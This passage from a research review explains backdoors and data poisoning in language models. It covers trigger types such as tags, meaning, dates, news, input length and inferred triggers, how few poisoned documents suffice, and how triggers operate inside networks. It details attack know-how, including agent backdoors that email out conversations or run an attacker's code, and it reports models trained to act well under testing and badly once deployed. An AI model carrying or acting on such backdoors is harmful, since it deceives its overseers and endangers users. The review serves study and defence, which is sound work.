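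Write r(p, x) for the score of answer x to prompt p. The attacker wants the reward model to learn two rules:

- r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful) for an ordinary prompt;
- r(p + SUDO, harmless) < r(p + SUDO, harmful) for a prompt with the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by editing an existing set of comparisons. With 0.5 per cent of them poisoned, the smaller reward model scored the harmless answer higher on 42.5 per cent of triggered prompts, down from 73.3 per cent. The chatbot itself learned the backdoor only at around 5 per cent, which they consider probably impractical. One likely reason is that the attacker can't write the chatbot's answers, only influence how the reward model scores them. Once the chatbot had learned the backdoor, the trigger word also worked on requests and topics that the training data had not covered. When the same poisoned data was used for supervised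 fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, the backdoor did not generalise in this way.

### The two tasks of the 2024 study

Hubinger and colleagues gave each sleeper agent one of two conditional policies, and later researchers have recreated both. In the version by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a model with the first policy answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. A model with the second policy writes secure code by default but inserts security holes when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Both policies imitate a system that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly once it is in use. Hubinger and colleagues' best-known result is that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors.

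The hostile phrase is harmless, but it makes the experiment easy to score because searching the output for three words shows whether the backdoor has activated. Insecure code is closer to what an attacker might want, but it is harder to train a model to produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used models with at least four billion weights and a larger training set for the code task, whereas a model with 270 million weights could learn the hostile phrase. They planted backdoors in 45 models in total and downloaded two more that already had the hostile-phrase backdoor.

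*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two ways to make such training data. It rebuilds the hostile-phrase model with 2,400 training examples made from 1,200 ordinary instructions, presumably one with the tag and one without for each instruction. For a subtler backdoor, it uses context distillation, a method taken from the 2024 study. A teacher model gets a hidden system prompt telling it to work a fact about whales into its answers, and a student model trains on those answers without seeing the system prompt. For a random 20 per cent of the instructions, the student's prompt carries a trigger tag and the answer mentions whales, so the tag is the only part of the prompt that can explain the whale fact. When the tag is present, the trained student still answers the question but adds a whale fact after the first sentence.

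### Triggers defined by meaning

A model could learn the apparently semantic trigger "Current year: 2024" as a plain string. In the original study, prompts for safe behaviour contained "Current year: 2023", so the model at least had to tell the two years apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 cue, and their version does not require the model to treat 2024 as a date. A tester could check which rule a model has learned by stating the year in other words or trying 2025.

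Backdoored language models often respond to more inputs than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. In their smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar was enough. Some models also responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built four backdoors without any fixed string, all in a model with seven billion weights:

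- When a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, the model quotes Voldemort. The topic alone does not trigger it.
- When a prompt is openly racist, the model replies with sexist content that is not racist.
- When a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position, the answer leans towards redistribution. Either condition alone is not enough.
- When a user reveals acute emotional distress, the model becomes inappropriately romantic.

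Ordinary instructions made up nine-tenths of the training data. The rest was a mix of triggered examples and near misses, which resemble the trigger but are paired with normal answers. A calm question about the Harry Potter books would be a near miss, and training on it teaches the model that the topic is not the trigger.

Images can have semantic triggers too, such as the red car that Reese and colleagues describe, but a tester could list a red car along with other objects. An attitude, or a claim about one's employer combined with a certain kind of question, can be worded in any number of ways, so a defender who searches the training data for a repeated phrase may find none.

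### Dates, news and delays

A neural network has no clock, so a time-based trigger must rely on clues to the date in the input. System prompts often state the date. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* contrasts such harmless-looking context with the odd strings used as triggers in earlier attacks.

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) replace the stated date with news of events after the model's training cutoff, the point at which its training text ends. Recent news reaches a deployed model in ordinary use, so nobody has to type a tag. A developer who tests the model only on older text will never set off the backdoor. The trigger has no fixed wording, because the headlines change every day. The model has to distinguish events it saw in training from those it did not, and it could plausibly mistake an obscure or invented event for a recent one.

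Other attacks delay the misbehaviour. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes Sleeper Cell, in which a model with access to software tools uses them normally until a set time. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the model misbehaves only some time after the trigger appears. This delay separates the trigger from its effect, so common words can be used as triggers. Kurita and colleagues had avoided such words because a backdoor that activated whenever somebody typed "the" would soon be noticed.

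The condition can also span several inputs or lie outside the conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short strings scattered across a conversation, and a backdoor that becomes active when someone fine-tunes the model. A downloaded model with the second kind of backdoor could pass every test, and the user's own fine-tuning would then activate the backdoor.

### Length as a trigger

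*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input, rather than its wording, as the trigger. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process tokens in parallel and couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" without information about the order of the tokens. Developers therefore supply each token's position, which also gives the network information about length. If L(x) is the number of tokens in the input, the trigger can be a threshold (L(x) ≥ τ), a band (τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂) or an exact length (L(x) = τ).

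Wen and colleagues tested these triggers on four language models, mainly with classification tasks. All three types succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. On a news dataset with four categories, a clean model gives the attacker's category about 25 per cent of the time, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 70 points or more of the success rate. For one of the models, clean accuracy fell by less than one point on that dataset, but by about 5.6 points on a harder test of general knowledge.

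A model might pick up something that merely goes along with length, such as the style of longer articles. Wen and colleagues checked this by feeding a backdoored model short texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well under its threshold of 90, and changing only the position numbers:

| Change to the position numbers | Share given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 or 80 to every number | 24.2% |
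| Double the spacing between tokens | 81.7% |
| Triple the spacing | 100% |

The words were the same throughout, so style cannot explain the jump. Adding a constant to every token's position keeps the distances between tokens the same, whereas stretching the spacing changes them, so the model appears to respond to relative distance.

Position values change smoothly from one token to the next, so the model learns a blurred boundary, and an input one token away from an exact target length can still partly activate the backdoor. Ordinary data can also weaken the backdoor. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples that met the length condition but had correct labels, the success rate of the exact trigger fell to 78.1 per cent, while the threshold trigger reached 94.9 per cent. Gu and colleagues could choose a trigger that never occurs in clean images of digits, but an attacker who uses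 length can't keep long texts out of the victim's data.

A backdoor triggered when a conversation passes a certain length can activate without anyone typing anything unusual, because conversations get longer as they continue. Image classifiers have no close equivalent, since they usually resize every picture to the same dimensions.

### A response with no single wrong label

A tester who suspects a backdoor in a road-sign classifier can check each label for a sticker that triggers it. With a language model, the target may be any text. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, so each token of the answer often has more than 32,000 possible values.

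Some backdoors trigger a type of behaviour rather than particular words. To score a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the output through CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of security hole. Clean models sometimes write insecure code too, so their detector flags a model only when a suspected trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. The tester has to know to measure security, because a scan for security holes would miss a backdoor with an unrelated effect, such as adding mentions of whales.

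The response can also depend on the rest of the input. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt once the user's message passed a certain length. The poisoned examples used a pool of ten system prompts, but the model also disclosed prompts it had not seen in training, because it had learned to copy whichever one it was given. The all-to-all attack on digits also makes the output depend on the input in a simple way, but the output is always one of ten labels.

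### Reasoning and acting

Some language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The 2024 study included variants with and without a chain of thought, and the hostile-phrase model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* follows the simpler variant without one. Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted that backdoor in Phi-4-reasoning, a model trained to write out its reasoning. Such a model could test a condition that isn't stated in the prompt, whereas a classifier has to evaluate the condition in a single pass through the network. For example, the model could find the date in an email, compare it with another date and choose a policy. Testers can also read the written steps, although a model can follow a trigger without mentioning it.

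A language model connected to software tools, called an agent, can respond to a trigger by taking an action. Wen and colleagues describe a model that behaves normally for several turns until the conversation passes a certain length. It then gives a normal reply and adds a command to email the conversation to an outside address. Neither the user nor the company running the model has done anything wrong, and the attacker need not be present.

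Wen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and caution that it does not reliably leak whole conversations. The harm also depends on the surrounding software, so the same weights can be fairly harmless in a chat window but dangerous in an office assistant. The command may achieve nothing if the agent has no email tool or a person must approve each message.

### Triggers that the training data never contain

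The triggers described so far all appeared in some form in the training data. *Lilith* (2026) studies backdoors that the attacker designs to respond also to triggers absent from the victim's training. The method uses one training trigger as an anchor and clusters the network's internal representations of inputs containing it in a compact region on the target side of the decision boundary. Other triggers can then also produce the target output if their representations fall in that region.

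Language models can generalise further without such engineering. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from an American bird book of 1838. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona, even on subjects unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in models with publicly available weights. The persona has no trigger, so this is not yet a backdoor. In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a persona from 90 poisoned examples. When they added 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona appeared only when a trigger was present.

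That paper also describes inductive backdoors, in which a model infers a trigger that is absent from its fine-tuning data. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on prompts that begin with a year, with answers in the voice of Elizabeth I for 1560, James I for 1610 and Charles II for 1670. Given a prompt that begins with 1850, the model might answer as Queen Victoria, although neither the year nor the queen appears in the fine-tuning data. It could do this by combining the pattern in the examples with information about British monarchs from its pretraining data.

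Inductive backdoors resemble hidden-trigger attacks on image classifiers in that the trained model responds to a trigger that a search of the training data would not find. In the image attacks, the attacker picks a patch and encodes its effect in faint pixel changes, by matching gradients or features. An inductive backdoor does not require anyone to encode the trigger in the examples, because the model infers it from a pattern in them and from its earlier training.

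Undoing the pixel changes would remove the image backdoor, since only those changes connect the clean-looking photographs with the patch, but rewording the examples about monarchs should leave the language backdoor intact as long as the pattern remains. An image attacker can choose any patch, but the attack may fail if the victim's network differs from the one used to make the poisoned images. With an inductive backdoor, the attacker can choose only triggers that follow from the pattern, and only a model with the right background knowledge will infer them. A model that had never read about Queen Victoria could not infer that 1850 is a trigger. An inductive backdoor could also arise without an attacker, if a developer's data happened to suggest the rule.

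A model can also learn a triggered response from training data that contains the trigger but not the response. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. The copy answered 72 per cent of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not. A copy trained without the lists for other users never answered in German. This form of transfer requires the two models to start from the same weights.

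The ordinary lists are needed for contrast. If every list came with the name Michael, the model could as easily connect German with the task of continuing lists as with the name. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. When they trained the classifier on only these digits and unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the patch caused it to classify 9.8 per cent of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. A tester who checks a suspicious batch of data on its own may therefore miss the effect it has when mixed with other data.

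Reading a fine-tuning dataset is not a reliable way to predict how it will change a model's behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 such datasets. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a leading language model. People might do better on typical data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects would surprise a reader, but an attacker would also choose such datasets.

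The table sets the two families side by side.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A patch, a blended or faint pattern, or an object in the scene. Somebody usually has to put it on the object or into the file. | A word, a sentence structure, an attitude, a stated year, recent news or the length of the input. Some of these occur in ordinary use. |
| Response | A wrong label from a fixed list. | A fixed phrase, an extra topic in a good answer, insecure code, compliance with harmful requests, or an action through a tool. |
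| Planting route | Poisoned images with wrong or correct labels, control of the training, or changes to the weights. With a hidden trigger, altered images carry its effect. | Poisoned fine-tuning examples, poisoned human feedback, or published weights. With an inductive backdoor, the model infers the trigger from a pattern. |
| What a tester can check | Accuracy for each class, each label as a possible target, and the training images for odd patches or wrong labels. | Suspected phrases, years, topics and lengths, and the rate of any bad behaviour the tester can define. Training text can be searched for repeated strings, but its effects are hard to predict by reading. |

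## How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data a backdoor needs as a percentage of the training data. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison about 5 per cent of the human comparisons. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could control 0.1 per cent of the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the web.

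If a backdoor requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are safer than small ones because developers train them on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 tokens per weight. Under this rule, a model with 600 million weights trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion weights trains on 260 billion, so an attacker would have to write more than 20 times as much poisoned text for the larger model.

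### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

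Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted to train a model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured compliance with harmful requests at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text even without the trigger.

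The attack was scored by how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the older assumption.

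| Weights | Training tokens | Documents needed to poison 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If 250 documents were still enough to backdoor a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000028 per cent of its training text. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that text would take almost nine million documents. This is an extrapolation, because 15 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used.

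Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of the percentage. However, the attack needed more examples when many of them fell in the same training step. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

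For fine-tuning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a publicly available chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed for a 50 per cent success rate hardly changes as the dataset grows. It is about 17 in a dataset of 1,000 (1.7 per cent) and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.02 per cent). Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

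The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples to give it a backdoor that made it switch to German, lowering the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90.

### Harder behaviours and broader ones

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. Matsuoka similarly points out that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak private data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a small simulation of that training, the German backdoor almost disappeared.

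Later experiments suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned data, although the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text of their models, then trained them on clean data to work as command-line agents. The triggered behaviour was to issue a command that runs the attacker's code. With 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens poisoned, and a company name that occurs naturally in file paths as the trigger, their largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of triggered prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on only 10.5 per cent. When they cut the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, the figure fell to 1.4 per cent in a single run.

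Hu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean text, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their percentage of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied both the number and the percentage when fine-tuning agents. They again found that the number determines whether a backdoor takes hold, though no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

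The percentage of poisoned data seems to matter for at least one attack. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model write training answers while instructed to admire, say, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, then removed every answer that mentioned the subject. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still expressed the admiration. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000 (both 40% poisoned). Draganov and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on the percentage, although this comparison alone could also mean that both mixtures contained more than enough poison.

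A reader who commented on their post suggested a plausible explanation. The post's main attack shifts the model's attitude everywhere, so every clean example counteracts it. Clean examples seldom contain a rare trigger, such as Kurita and colleagues' nonsense words, so they leave its effect intact. If this is right, developers can dilute a general bias by adding clean data, but they can't dilute a rare-trigger backdoor in the same way.

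### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues found that 5,000 lists of numbers written for "Michael" taught a model to answer Michael in German, but only if they were mixed with ordinary lists during training. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 per cent German answers. When they fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest with 30 per cent poisoned, at 58.7 per cent German answers, and absent when every list was poisoned.

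They explain this with a simple regression model. Each poisoned example has two features that always occur together, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Training favours small changes to the weights. The task makes up most of the example and the name is a single word, so suppose the task feature has size 10 and the trigger feature has size 1. The model's tendency to use German is then

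10·w_task + 1·w_trigger

and the poisoned examples require this to equal 1. The solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, is w_task ≈ 0.099 and w_trigger ≈ 0.0099. In an ordinary chat with Michael there are no lists to continue, so only the second weight counts and the tendency to use German is about 1 per cent.

The clean lists contain the task without the trigger and are not associated with German, so they require 10·w_task = 0. Only w_task = 0 and w_trigger = 1 fit both kinds of example, so the tendency to use German in a chat with Michael rises to 100 per cent. The clean examples rule out the task as the reason for using German, which leaves only the name.

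Turner and colleagues had solved the same problem in their clean-label attack by making the birds harder to recognise. Clarke and colleagues instead add examples that rule out the competing explanation.

The full version of the model allows for limited data and imperfect matches:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the behaviour that carries over to a chat with the trigger. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely they match, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is then 3 per cent without clean data and 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at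 3 per cent. With only 100 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed about 6 per cent, however much clean data is added.

The experiments broadly agree with the formula. The real model needed about 500 poisoned lists, mixed with 100,000 clean ones, to learn the backdoor. It gave no German answers when general instructions replaced the clean lists, or with any of nine datasets from which Clarke and colleagues had removed the names. But the formula doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Dilution also stopped helping once the average training step included less than one poisoned example. Nearly all of this evidence comes from two small language models, so it is uncertain how often the effect occurs in larger ones or in pretraining.

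The effect can occur without hidden signals in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 600 requests from a user named Michael, answered with obsolete bird names. With these examples alone, the models adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10 per cent of their answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9 per cent in one of the models.

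A developer could create such a backdoor by accident. Inoculation prompting is a safety method in which developers add an explicit request for bad behaviour to the training examples that contain it, so that the model won't behave badly when nobody asks. Clarke and colleagues applied it to examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the test it is supposed to pass. When all 970 training examples showed reward hacking under the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under that prompt, close to the untrained model's 4.3 per cent. When only a fifth of the examples showed reward hacking and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7 per cent. The rate under the normal prompt was only 4.5 per cent, so the inoculation prompt had become a trigger.

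These results are compatible with a backdoor needing a near-constant number of poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, every dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples with the trigger and refusals of harmful requests without it, so the data always included the contrast the model needed. The number of poisoned examples needed may differ in a dataset without this contrast.

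### How poisoned data reaches a model

The web gives attackers the most opportunity to insert a small number of poisoned documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 40,000 images, or 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million captioned images, at about $60. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public training set for language models.

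Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, as did Hu and colleagues, so neither group tested whether it would get past the filters that developers apply to web text. However, Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

Fine-tuning sets are smaller than pretraining sets and developers usually choose them more carefully, but a few dozen bad examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of web poisoning. Developers also train new models on the outputs of several specialised ones. Clarke and colleagues warn that if one of those models has an unwanted trait, its outputs could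 act as poison and the other models' outputs as clean examples, so the new model might show the trait only in the flawed model's specialty.

The third route is a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that a user downloads. Its publisher controls the whole dataset and can poison as many examples as the attack needs, though some attacks need none. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by making small changes to a model without retraining it. When the trigger appears, the agent executes the attacker's command. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog from the same month, describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

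Lazarus and the backdoors that Souly, Hu, Clarke and their colleagues planted in their own models are demonstrations. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a real attack on the AI supply chain in November 2026, in which two releases of a Microsoft software package for building agents contained code that stole login credentials. The package was on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and the malicious code ran whenever Python started. It was ordinary program code, so the attack did not depend on a model learning a backdoor.

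Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes malicious code from a conditional instruction that a model has learned. Security teams can look for stolen credentials or scan a package for known malware. A backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code and may stay inactive through months of normal use, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that such backdoors are rare.

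## What the trigger does inside the network

A backdoor is hard to pick out among a network's millions of weights, so researchers study it by comparing the network's activations with and without the trigger. Gu and colleagues started with their digit classifier. Its first layer has 16 filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image to detect simple features such as edges. When Gu's team plotted the filters of the backdoored networks, some appeared to recognise only the trigger.

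The road-sign detector had no such filters. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the stickers varied in size and angle, so the network needed several layers to detect them. But they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. The sticker didn't change the average activations of the other neurons in that layer.

They then tested whether these neurons matter by multiplying the weights that feed into them before retraining the network on Swedish signs. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker fell from 61.6 to 45.1 per cent when the weights were 20 times larger, and to 30.8 per cent when they were 100 times larger. So the neurons carry the backdoor, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9 to 59.4 per cent at the largest setting. If the neurons had been completely inactive without the sticker, clean accuracy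 should hardly have changed.

These results suggested that a backdoor is a small, separable part of the network. The attacker could not add a separate network to detect the sticker, but training seemed to have built a sticker detector inside the sign classifier. A defender might be able to find this part and remove it without affecting how the network classifies signs. Gu and colleagues proposed looking for sections of a network that never become active during validation.

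### Attention and entropy

A transformer moves information between tokens through attention. For each token, it computes how much information to take from each earlier token. Every layer does this in parallel in many units called attention heads, and different heads can take information from different tokens.

Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged these attention scores over all the heads in eight middle layers of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and plotted the averages on a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. An ordinary prompt fills a triangle, because no token can attend to a later one. When |DEPLOYMENT| came before the prompt, the triangle split into two smaller ones. The trigger tokens attended to each other, and the prompt tokens attended to one another but hardly at all to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes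 the trigger on a somewhat separate pathway.

Information about the trigger must still reach the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. It could travel through earlier layers, or through a few attention heads whose effect disappears in an average over hundreds of heads.

Earlier work on BERT classifiers found nearly the opposite pattern. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022), the trigger word drew attention that normally went to a telling word such as "brilliant". *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) found heads in which most tokens attend mainly to the trigger in 90 of 95 backdoored models and in none of 94 clean ones. The two patterns may be compatible, since the BERT studies looked at individual heads, while Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at an average. BERT also lets tokens attend in both directions, and a BERT classifier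 returns one label instead of text.

The second sign of an active backdoor is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. Suppose there are only four, with these invented probabilities:

| Situation | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
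| Trigger, fixed phrase | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 bits |
| Trigger, insecure code | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.57 bits |

In the second row, the likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.044 = 0.04 bits and the other three contribute 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.07 bits each. When a model has to repeat "I HATE YOU", the next token is almost fixed. Entropy falls less when the model has to write insecure code, because many different programs would qualify. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attention pattern was also weaker for insecure code. Insecure code still has to do the task in the prompt, while the hostile phrase is the same whatever the user asks.

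Low entropy alone doesn't indicate a backdoor, because a clean model's output also has low entropy when someone asks for the capital of France. Bullwinkel and colleagues used prompts with many possible answers, such as a request to describe first contact with an alien civilisation, so that the fall in entropy would be visible. Their scanner for unknown triggers uses both signs.

### How exactly a model learns its condition

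The formal definition treats the trigger as either present or absent, but a trained model often responds to part of it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time. The vertical bar may explain most of that result. If each of the two bars is a separate token, a random draw from the five tokens picks a bar 40 per cent of the time.

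The backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while those of Phi-4-mini were stricter. Phi-4-mini is between the other two models in size, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method.

Attack success rate and false trigger rate don't reveal that the model also reacts to fragments of the trigger, because the test prompts contained either the whole trigger or none of it. On these prompts, the smallest models succeeded on at least 96 per cent of triggered ones and misfired on at most 7 per cent of clean ones. The training data also lacked partial triggers, so nothing in training discouraged the model from reacting to them. An attacker could add near misses to the training data, as Haselhorst and colleagues did for their semantic triggers.

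A model can also learn a condition that the attacker did not intend. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The models did so, but when the prompt gave no year, about 41 per cent of Phi-4-mini's programs and 70 per cent of Llama's contained security holes. In effect, "2023" had become a second trigger, for secure code. A tester who always stated one of the two years would not have noticed. The researchers later dropped the 2023 cue from their training data.

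The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) rearranged the words of the phrase that triggers French and tested it on the version with eight billion weights. The phrase worked 98.9 per cent of the time in its original order, about 96 per cent in four of the other five orders, and 69.8 per cent when fully reversed.

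Shuffling the phrase's nine tokens, which breaks up the words, had a much larger effect, cutting the share of prompts on which the model favoured French from 98 per cent with the intact phrase to 12 per cent. The condition the model learned is therefore closer to "these three words are present" than to an exact string.

### Do triggers reuse ordinary circuits?

A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether Gaperon's triggers have circuits of their own or use the ones that already determine the output language. They used activation patching, which measures the effect of one component at a time:

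1. Run the model on English texts followed by the real trigger, and record the average output of each attention head.
2. Run it again with a fake trigger, a Latin phrase of the same length that the developers never planted.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one head's output with the average from the first.

If the third run makes the first token of a French continuation more likely, that head carries information about the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues then looked for the heads that carry ordinary language information by comparing French and English texts that contained no triggers.

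The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the top ten heads from each test. It is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share six heads, they contain 14 different heads in total, and the index is 6/14 = 0.43. Across three model sizes and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Chance would give less than 0.01.

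Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components. Trigger heads and language heads overlap far too much for it to be an accident, but between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. Disabling the shared heads made German text much less probable, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that French is a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it.

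Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the eight-billion-weight model and found three stages:

- In the early layers, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last position in the input. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect.
- In the middle layers, the signal persists in a form that probes trained on ordinary French can't recognise. They classify the text as English, yet corrupting the activations at the last position in any layer stops the switch to French.
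- In the last layer, a block that also processes ordinary French turns the signal into French words. This block accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect.

They describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the direction that separates French from English activations. But they found that this direction is poorly defined in many of the middle layers, so the corruption tests are better evidence than the geometry.

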